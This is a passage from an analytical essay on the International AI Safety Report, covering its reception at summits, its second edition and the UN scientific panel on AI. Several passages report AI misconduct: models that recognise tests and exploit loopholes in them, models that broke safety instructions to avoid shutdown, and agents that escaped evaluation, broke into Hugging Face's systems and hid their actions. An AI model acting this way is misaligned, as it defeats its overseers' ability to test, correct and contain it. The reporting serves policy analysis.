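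A finding about AI could not have followed this route in Paris. For example, no government had agreed to a sentence about the evidence that OpenAI's o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The summit had no scientific committee in which one delegation could ask to welcome the report and another would have to object. A delegation that lost the argument also could not have counted on reopening it at a later session, because each host country set its own agenda.

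The climate finding was also based on a goal that governments had agreed on in the Paris Agreement, limiting warming to 1.5°C, so scientists could work out what the goal required without recommending anything. Thresholds for severe risk would have been the nearest equivalent for AI, but they were missing. Without a threshold, nobody is obliged to act when a model's score on a test of biological knowledge rises.

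### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Research on scientific advice helps to identify the report's weakness. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings, Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies of experts advising decision-makers and found that the use of such advice depends on its credibility, relevance and legitimacy. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines credible information as meeting accepted scientific standards, relevant information as helping people with the decisions they face, and legitimate information as coming from a fair process that took account of the interests and values of the people concerned. Advice needs enough of all three, so excellent science cannot make up for a process that governments do not regard as theirs.

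The AI report's greatest strength was its credibility. People complained about its length, tone and subject, but hardly anyone in Paris disputed its evidence.

The AI report was weaker on relevance, at least for the hosts. Pouget and colleagues had warned of this six months in advance. Their paper came out of a workshop held in July 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and an Oxford research group. Its two dozen authors include Kwan Yee Ng, one of the AI report's writers, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later criticised the summit. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the report left out the benefits of AI and widely used tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. They thought a narrow focus on advanced AI risks could frustrate countries that mainly wanted to build their own AI industries, and gave China and France as examples. Without such countries'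 support, they wrote, the findings "may not translate into robust global action".

A broader report would have taken longer to write and given governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might have worried that other subjects were drawing attention away from the risks.

Legitimacy was also a problem. The supporting countries were mostly rich, and one person had full control of the text. More than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, but only 30 had a nominee on the panel, so most of the countries there had played no part in the report. The lack of a nominee can't explain the hosts' silence, however, since France and India each had one.

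### The price of government approval

The IPCC process, including approval, typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. On that schedule, an AI assessment commissioned at Bletchley would appear between 2028 and 2030. Much of the important evidence in the January 2025 report came from a model released only four months earlier.

Most of those years are spent on work other than approval, though. The special report on 1.5°C took two and a half years, and under the IPCC's rules for a synthesis report, governments receive the draft eight weeks before the session. Bengio's writers finished on 5 December 2024, and the report was published 55 days later, one day short of eight weeks. Governments could, in principle, have read a summary in that time and met to approve it shortly before the summit. But OpenAI announced its o3 results during those weeks. Bengio could respond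 with a note on his own authority, whereas delegates would have had to reopen the text or approve one that was already out of date.

Governments can also weaken what they approve. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes the approval session as governments' last opportunity to control the meaning of the findings. In 2014, governments fought over a graph of emissions from richer and poorer countries and a paragraph on the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Some authors later complained that the result was a summary by policymakers, not for policymakers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* says the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that softened the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report.

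Other evidence is more encouraging. Mach and colleagues compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, governments had cut large blocks of highly political material in a few cases, but most of the summaries became longer and clearer, with more examples. *Changing climate change* also describes how a 2013 summary came to include the carbon budget, which links warming to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, despite opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. It was reportedly the last part to be approved. The authors had expected resistance and had prepared the underlying chapter carefully.

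The passages on loss of control would have been harder to defend in this way, because the experts disagreed about the risk. A session in late January 2025 would also have given the Trump administration, then only days old, a say over every line. The session might have ended with no mention of loss of control, or with no summary at all. A weak text was a serious risk, though not inevitable, since governments had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

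The Katowice dispute also shows that approval does not guarantee that governments will accept a finding, let alone act on it. Four countries that had approved a summary in October refused to welcome the report in December. *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report* quotes the US State Department's explanation that to welcome it "would denote endorsement". But the four countries had to refuse openly, and another delegate drew applause for calling it "ludicrous" not to welcome the report. The AI report's independence from governments let its experts write freely, but it also meant that no government in Paris had to say whether it accepted their evidence.

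Some assessments have had influence without government approval. Pouget and colleagues describe the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose reports governments commission and review but do not approve. The UN General Assembly acknowledges them in resolutions. The committee does, however, work in a calmer field than AI. Pouget and colleagues also mention the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and the UN later used in its own work. Both cases suggest that the AI report's lack of a body committed to receiving it mattered at least as much as its lack of government approval.

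Proposals for AI assessments have tried to combine independence with political commitment. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) called for an international body in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Pouget and colleagues preferred two reports. Independent scientists would continue to assess advanced AI at least once a year, and the UN would run a slower, broader process in which governments negotiated the text, as they do at the IPCC. The UN could formally request the independent report as material for its own.

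Three months after the Paris summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed another compromise. An advisory council would aim for consensus on the final text but could amend or approve it by a two-thirds majority, so that no single government could block a finding.

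## The second report and its reception in New Delhi

Planning for a second edition of the International AI Safety Report began in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing of the first report, stayed on as advisers for the planning phase (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, contributors' list). The experts published two short updates and the full second report within sixteen weeks, between October 2025 and February 2026. Bengio was still the chair, and the British government and Mila still provided the secretariat, but one government, the United States, had left.

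### Why the experts published more often

Bengio saw the limits of a yearly report when OpenAI announced its o3 results in the weeks between the end of writing on the first edition and its publication. In his foreword to the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The first of these shorter reports came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

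The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) gave some of the figures that had persuaded them not to wait. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. The success rate on a test of writing working code to exploit a real software flaw at the first attempt had risen from below 10% to almost 30%. In January, the best systems could complete software tasks that would take a person about 40 minutes with a 50% success rate, and by the time of the update they could do the same for tasks that would take over two hours. All these figures were out of date a year later, which supports updating the report frequently.

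The second update covered safeguards, and much of it was discouraging. According to the UK government's edition, attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's protections about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness. Developers had tried to make openly downloadable models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but other people could reverse this by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. On the positive side, at least 12 companies now had a published plan for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The companies had written these voluntary plans themselves, and governments had still not set the thresholds they had promised in Seoul.

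Neither update was timed for a summit. The first full report had been written for Paris, so its reception depended heavily on the French hosts. An update published in October could reach ministries without waiting for a host government to put it on a programme, but it had no audience of leaders and nobody was due to respond to it.

### Which governments remained

The first report listed nominees from 30 countries on its Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists nominees from 29 countries, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The United States is the only country from the first list missing from the second.

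The change is easy to miss because the launch announcement from PR Newswire (2026) refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if the total includes the three organisations.

| | First report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 29 |
| United States | Nominee from the Commerce Department | None |
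| China, France and India | All three have nominees | All three have nominees |
| Ministers who wrote forewords | French and British, jointly | British and Indian, separately |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | 14 | 18 |

Bengio confirmed at the launch that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. The officials may have objected to something in the text, but the Trump administration was also withdrawing from various international bodies and agreements. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that, at a UN Security Council debate the previous autumn, the United States had strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on governing AI.

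The dates also suggest that the Paris summit did not cause the American withdrawal. Both Key Updates still gave the number of countries as 30, and the second appeared more than nine months after the summit. Unless that number was left over from the first report, the United States withdrew in the ten weeks before the second report was published.

Their absence did not prevent publication, which needed no government's approval. American companies continued to take part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of both editions, and OpenAI was added to the list of reviewers for the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu was no longer on that list, although China kept its nominee. The withdrawal probably weakened the report's influence most in Washington. Panel members had been expected to promote the first report's findings in their own countries, and the United States, which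 has most of the leading AI developers, no longer had a member to do so.

"Backing" had always been a loose term for the other governments' involvement, and the second edition defined it more strictly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the panel had "provided technical feedback only" and endorsed no particular policy. The 29 governments had therefore each kept an expert in the process, which is a sign of continued interest but not of agreement with the findings.

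### A narrower subject

The second report covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. The experts dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, along with separate chapters on market concentration and on the research gap between countries. They kept the effects on jobs and added a section on human autonomy, which includes the effects of relying on AI for decisions and of forming attachments to AI companions. The report is 220 pages long, down from nearly 300 in the first edition.

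Bengio said the report's scope was narrowed because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN Panel. He did not mention the political drawback. The experts removed several of the subjects on which the first report had most in common with the Paris statement, so a host with France's priorities would find less to use in the second edition.

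India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second report that was more specific than the one Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle had signed a year before. He picked out three practical methods from the report: tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a particular precaution if a test reveals a particular danger. He wrote that the world's methods for managing AI risk were "still immature". He also linked safety to India's own concerns, including fair access to data and computing power.

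### What the experts now found on catastrophic risk

The biggest change in the second report's coverage of biology concerned novices, about whom the first report had little evidence. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. These safeguards are evidence of caution more than of danger, since the companies had not shown that their models gave such help. Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would hold people back.

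The experts now had more real-world evidence on cyber security. The first report had said that state-backed groups were reportedly using AI for supporting tasks. A year later, the experts wrote that criminals and state-associated attackers were "actively using" general-purpose AI in their operations. They also cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. The first report had already given a figure of 79% for o1 on a different set of flaws, so the wider use by attackers is the more important finding. The experts still could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

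The experts again judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. But they reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. The first Key Update had cautioned that the evidence for misleading behaviour came from a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories. Even so, the finding also matters for biological and cyber risks, because much of what anyone knows about them comes from testing models before release, and those results are less reliable if a model behaves differently under test.

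The experts also tried to present uncertainty in a way that governments could use more easily. They included four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD and ranging from stagnation to sharp acceleration, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods. The first report had mostly listed possible rates of progress and noted that specialists disagreed about them.

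The chair went somewhat further than the report in an interview for its launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that the means of managing risks were not keeping up. He thought this put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He predicted that countries would come to see an agreement as being in their interest, but made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair, a distinction he had not always kept so clear in Paris. He expected informal coordination from New Delhi, but no treaties.

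### The session of 20 February

Bengio presented the second report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on the morning of 20 February 2026. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch, he then discussed it with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development; Alondra Nelson, the former Biden adviser; and Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated.

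Bengio named AI agents when asked what had changed most since 2025. A person using a chatbot reads each answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so there is less oversight. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and he found the early signs "a bit concerning". He asked the public and the media to stop waiting for a single moment when AI reaches human level, because a system that is weak at many tasks can already be dangerous at one.

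Beaumont was most worried about cyber security and biology. He said AI could already help at many stages of a cyber attack, but his institute had not yet seen it carry out a whole attack by itself. He praised the report, but attributed his priorities to his background in national security and the work of his own staff of about 100 researchers.

Teo explained why a small country should care about the safety of technology it does not make. She said that Singapore builds no aircraft, but could not run a major airport without attending to how others build and maintain them. She also described a law, passed the year before, that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. She warned that badly aimed rules could give citizens a false promise of protection.

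Later she spoke frankly about what her fellow ministers in South-East Asia would listen to. Almost all of them were upset about harmful images, and many cared about cyber security. If the discussion felt too theoretical, she said, "we risk losing my colleagues' attention". She did not mention biological weapons, and she came closest to discussing loss of control when she said that attacks on groups of AI agents could easily get out of hand.

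Her comments suggest that the findings on catastrophic risk had limited influence on other politicians. She takes AI safety seriously and had attended the Tony Blair Institute's forum in Paris, but she judged that her colleagues would engage with the subject mainly through harms their voters already complained about. The second report still covers those harms, but the experts had narrowed its focus towards the risks that were hardest for her to raise.

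Nelson defended a broad definition of safety, arguing that job anxiety, manipulation and the loss of human autonomy could together weaken democracy even if none was a catastrophe alone. She said she had stayed with the project because Bengio paid attention to these broader risks. She did not mention that the new edition covered fewer subjects than the last. Bengio agreed and added that such effects could also become catastrophic, though more slowly, because so many people would be using the systems.

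### Policy options without a recommendation

When Tiedrich asked who should evaluate AI models, Bengio replied that a step was missing between the report and political decisions. Scientists, economists and social scientists could set out reasonable options for governments, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each based on the evidence, without saying which to choose. He called the ban on recommendations "a great mandate" to start from, and thought politicians should still choose between competing values.

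A list of policy options that included doing nothing would address a weakness that had mattered in Paris. Governments could accept every measurement in the first report without knowing what those measurements implied for policy. The list would make readers consider the consequences of inaction, and it would be compatible with the rule that climate assessments should be relevant to policy but neutral about it.

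People disagree about consequences as well as values. For example, the expected benefit of a rule that delays the release of a powerful model depends on how likely that model is to cause serious harm, and the experts had been unable to agree on how likely loss of control was. They could give a range of answers about the rule's value, but a range from "useless" to "essential" would not help a minister much. Choosing which options to list is also partly political, and a government that disliked the list could accuse the experts of making recommendations indirectly.

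Nelson spoke next and did not take up the idea. She returned to evaluation and called on researchers to agree on a few common standards. She had said earlier that the report already made "some nods to policy" at the end of each section, so the gap may be smaller than Bengio implied. "I think we all know what needs to be done," she said, and she hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines".

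### How New Delhi compared with Paris

The second report had a more prominent place at the New Delhi summit than the first had in Paris, where the known presentations were all side events. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had written in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report, and Digital Watch lists a session on it among the summit's events.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
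|---|---|---|
| Place in the programme | At least three presentations, none known to have been in the summit building | One hour within the summit |
| Serving ministers | Several at a private forum, but no record of which of them heard Bengio | Teo, on the panel |
| Host country's minister | Joint foreword with general praise | Own foreword, with specific methods from the report |
| Summit text | Does not mention the report | Statement due on 21 February; mention of the report not established |

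The improvement was modest. The session's title referred to "digital ministers", but Teo was the only minister on the panel, and no head of government took part. Four of the five people on stage were connected with the report, including Nelson and Tiedrich, who were senior advisers to it, and Beaumont, whose institute supplied part of its secretariat. They were well qualified to explain the findings but unlikely to test them as a sceptical official would.

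Common Dreams (2026) reported that delegates from dozens of countries were preparing to issue a statement on Saturday, the day after the session. Nobody in the discussion mentioned that statement or suggested that the findings had helped to shape it. Even a sentence welcoming the report would have been a limited success, as the Katowice compromise on climate science had shown.

### Official use outside the summits

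Governments can also use a scientific assessment in laws, guidance and parliamentary inquiries, where a summit host does not control the agenda. A citation shows that an official knew of the report, but showing that the report influenced the content would require more evidence, such as a definition, threshold or finding that came from it rather than from one of the many other sources on AI risk.

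Some official publications only publicize the report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* presents the findings and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. The page helps Australian officials find the report but does not commit them to act on it.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" for the effects of many people using AI across society, such as lost jobs. The EU's AI Act, which was adopted before the first full report came out, uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company that follows the Act therefore works with a different category from the report's, even where the two cover the same dangers. The report also says that a few jurisdictions were turning some voluntary safety practices into legal requirements, but this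 is no evidence that lawmakers used the report.

Britain is a likely place to look for the project's influence, since it has funded and staffed so much of the work. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, an inquiry report on AI safety and security. The committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, much as Bengio had said at the launch in February. It listed ten gaps in British policy, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds. The International AI Safety Report had included thresholds among its open questions nearly two years earlier.

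The resemblance does not prove a connection. The committee relied on its own witnesses for the claim about the pace of AI, and on biological weapons it cited a speech by the head of MI5, the domestic security service. It also pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Nine days earlier, Macron had also cited past events to justify the Paris Call. By late 2026 politicians could point to actual events instead of only forecasts, so they had less need of a scientific assessment to make the argument.

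Much as Bengio had proposed in New Delhi, the committee also set out five approaches: targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It wrote that each had limits if a government pursued it alone. Unlike Bengio's scientists, the members of parliament were free to say what they wanted, and they recommended that the government explain how it would make these different kinds of law work together.

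## The United Nations scientific panel and the search for a permanent home

The International AI Safety Report had no permanent home when it came out in January 2025. Britain would provide the secretariat until governments agreed on an international home, and Bengio would stay as chair for 2025. The UK government said in its press release that day that the choice would be informed by talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, in the Network of AI Safety Institutes (which links national bodies that study and test AI), and in "other forums". The governments that met in Paris two weeks later did not choose a home, but they reaffirmed their commitment to set up a UN Panel, which would do similar work.

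### From the Global Digital Compact to a resolution

The plan for a UN Panel predates the first full edition of the report. An advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 recommended a scientific panel, a global policy dialogue and a fund to reduce inequalities between countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion*. Governments adopted the first two ideas in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 but left the details for later.

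Diplomats in New York were working on those details while the leaders met in Paris. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first informal consultation on 17 January 2025 and a second with member states on 19 February, eight days after the summit closed. The first full draft followed in March, and by 12 May governments had reached a fifth reading. This may be partly why nobody settled the report's future in Paris. A government that wanted the UN to take over the scientific work had little reason to commit to another arrangement before it knew what the UN would create.

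The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and publish one summary report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects as needed. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members face much the same ban on recommendations as Bengio's writers.

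Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Panel also has a regular audience of governments, which the International AI Safety Report lacked in Paris. Its members present their annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. But governments do not have to respond to the findings, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its own two co-chairs rather than a negotiated text. Only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must go further, by consulting governments and agreeing "common understandings" on priorities before a review of the Global Digital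 Compact.

The General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. The UN's staff support it "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. At a UN briefing to launch the Panel's first report, Guterres began by describing the organisation's cash shortage, caused by member states that pay late or not in full.

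The mandate is also limited to non-military AI. The Panel is not permanent, because the Assembly can decide whether to continue it during the review of the Compact, at a session that opens in September 2027.

### The vote on the members

Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, the Inquirer reported. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

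The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her government would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she objected to the way the UN had chosen the members. Her objection about authority applies more to the Dialogue than to the Panel, which has no power to regulate or even to recommend regulation. The second International AI Safety Report had come out nine days earlier, also without American backing. The United States had not asked for a vote on the founding resolution the previous August.

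Most other speakers supported the Panel but wanted different things from it. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, had asked for members to be chosen transparently and on merit, from different regions and disciplines. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a core issue. The EU's members, including France, emphasised scientific excellence and independence. Britain, which ran the other assessment, asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to state institutions.

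The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They include Balaraman Ravindran, who was also India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for the first International AI Safety Report. The members elected as their co-chairs Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Bengio, who was also leading the International AI Safety Report.

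### How the Panel's first report differs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the second International AI Safety Report. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half. Its figures stop in May.

| | International AI Safety Report, second edition | UN Panel's preliminary report |
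|---|---|---|
| Length | 220 pages | About 60 pages |
| Who decides the text | Bengio, as chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Governments' part | 29 countries nominated experts, who commented on drafts | The General Assembly appointed the members |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks in seven domains |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
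| Where scientists presented it | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Global Dialogue, Geneva |

The UN panel's members gave much more room to benefits, and the French hosts of 2025 would have welcomed much of what they wrote. They reported that AI had helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, and that this worked because a care network was already in place to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but the pupils who had relied on it did worse in a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm.

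*The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report published in 2024, covered topics ranging from bias and disinformation to loss of control. Bengio's group has since dropped several of the broader topics, and the UN Panel covers many of them.

The UN panel's members wrote in their executive summary that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their reasons were that novices might use AI maliciously in fields from fraud to biotechnology, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They added that AI systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The summary covers all of this in one paragraph, and the body of the report discusses security in the same chapter as AI's use of energy and water.

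The members' evidence was most detailed on cyber security. They described tests of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had developed but withheld from general release. Within weeks, advanced models had found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 exercises in reproducing known flaws, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The members mentioned possible help with biological threats only in a clause of the same passage, whereas the first International AI Safety Report had described the stages between an idea and a weapon.

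The need for agreement also affected what the UN panel wrote. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds who have to agree will settle near the centre, and the most disputed findings need the most evidence. This consensus makes the warning about catastrophe harder to dismiss as one faction's view. But the members stated that they did not necessarily endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which of them doubted that warning. Bengio's group had been more open about its own disagreement over loss of control.

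Reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs for recommendations. One asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that if the members recommended policies, their work "would become very politicized" and the evidence would suffer. Ressa said that leaving policy out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, and that policy prescriptions would come in Geneva.

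### The reception in Geneva

Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026. In a speech the United Nations published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he told governments that the Panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". He summed up the science in three warnings, about speed, power and truth. Five days earlier, Ressa had given the press three headlines from the same report: the pace was not slowing, power was concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". Guterres replaced the last of these with a warning about disinformation. He said institutions were "not ready for machines that decide", but did not mention catastrophic harm from loss of control or from biological weapons.

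His proposals were more specific than anything in the Paris statement. He asked for common baselines for the most capable systems and common methods for evaluating risk. He also called for a pledge that companies would test any AI system that children can access, and for support for a global fund.

The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue also seemed more concerned with inequality than with catastrophe in their interviews in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up, though he also worried about AI in the wrong hands. Egriselda López of El Salvador pointed out that some countries still lacked basic connectivity. In the same article, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Josephine Teo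 had described roughly the same gap in New Delhi between the experts' concerns and those of her fellow ministers.

Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were stepping through the door "together", but the United States had voted against the Panel in February and had called the Dialogue an overreach. China had supported the Panel, and by late July the gap between the two countries was the subject of a briefing by Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

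Some coverage of the UN panel's preliminary report led with catastrophic risk, unlike the journalists' coverage in Paris. A Reuters story, published by Business Standard as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), opened with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) began with the release but quoted Bengio's warning in full. Bengio's standing was much the same as in 2025, but he now had the UN's name behind him and a report intended for every government.

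### One assessment or two

The original argument for keeping both assessments was that they would do different jobs. Participants in the 2024 Carnegie and Oxford workshop wanted a fast report by independent scientists and a slower, broader one that governments would negotiate at the UN.

The Panel that governments created does not fit this plan very well. Governments do not negotiate its text, and its members have worked fast. On 21 September 2026 they published their first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of an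 AI system: it has a goal its makers did not intend, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The members first saw the incident as a failure of basic cyber security. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. The brief is very close to the core subject of the International AI Safety Report, even though it came from a body that was expected to work slowly and cover a broad range of topics.

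Technical depth is a better reason for having two reports. The International AI Safety Report covers a narrower subject in more than three times as many pages, and developers review its drafts. The UN Panel has a broader membership, including doctors, economists and a philosopher. That range suits a report on subjects ranging from farming to child safety, but it leaves fewer specialists for questions such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

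The UN Panel's advantage over the International AI Safety Report is legitimacy. Most of the countries at the Paris summit had no nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel. The UN Panel's members include experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, as well as Russia and Iran, and 117 governments voted for them. A minister from a country that had no part in the Bletchley process can't easily dismiss the Panel's findings as other countries' science. The broad membership also means that some governments distrust some of the members, as Ukraine's abstention showed.

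People who prefer a single assessment can point to the duplication. Both groups describe the same "evidence dilemma" and review much of the same research, and a small ministry may not have anyone free to read even one of the reports. The groups also define loss of control differently, so a government could quote whichever definition suited it. Bengio and colleagues used the term in 2025 for cases with no clear way of regaining control. The UN members use it for a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which could include an episode that engineers end within hours. The Hugging Face incident was at most a warning under the 2025 definition, but it could count as a small case of loss of control under the UN one.

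Authority is also divided because Bengio speaks for both groups and for himself. Two days after the brief appeared, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called for governments to license the most capable AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He also called the dangers "real and imminent", whereas the Panel had refused to make predictions. He was entitled to say so as a scientist, but a government that wants to dismiss either report as advocacy can cite his speeches.

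Merging the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report would solve some of these problems but leave no backup if the merged body lost its support. The Panel could lose its mandate in the coming review, and Britain could stop paying for the report, but both are unlikely to happen at once, so the duplication is useful while neither has secure funding. If the UN formally used the British-run report as material for its own, as the workshop had suggested, governments would at least know how the two were related.

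### Where both bodies stood in late 2026

Britain was still hosting the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair, when the second edition came out in February 2026. As far as is publicly known, no government had offered a permanent home by early December 2026, and nobody had announced a third edition, though this does not mean the project has ended. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, is due to present its next annual report at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

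On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's call to action focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, although participants also urged support for an initiative to keep the most capable models under human control.

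Guterres connected the framework to the Panel the next day at the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he described the Panel as giving all countries "the same evidence to work from" and the Dialogue as giving each of them a voice, and that he said governments must use both to build cooperation. The Panel would therefore inform the framework, but he did not propose it as the independent overseer, a role its mandate would not cover. His plan did not include the International AI Safety Report. The report could still influence the framework indirectly, through Bengio and through any of its findings that the UN Panel takes up.

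The framework faces obstacles that a scientific assessment cannot remove. In September, President Trump brought together leading AI executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Two weeks before Guterres spoke, the signatories of Macron's Paris declaration on AI safety and security had promised a common framework of their own for evaluating models. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, but they did not assign the task to the UN.

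Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His deadline for the framework he wants the Panel to inform is November 2027, during the General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. Governments could therefore be deciding whether to keep the Panel while they are supposed to be finishing the framework.
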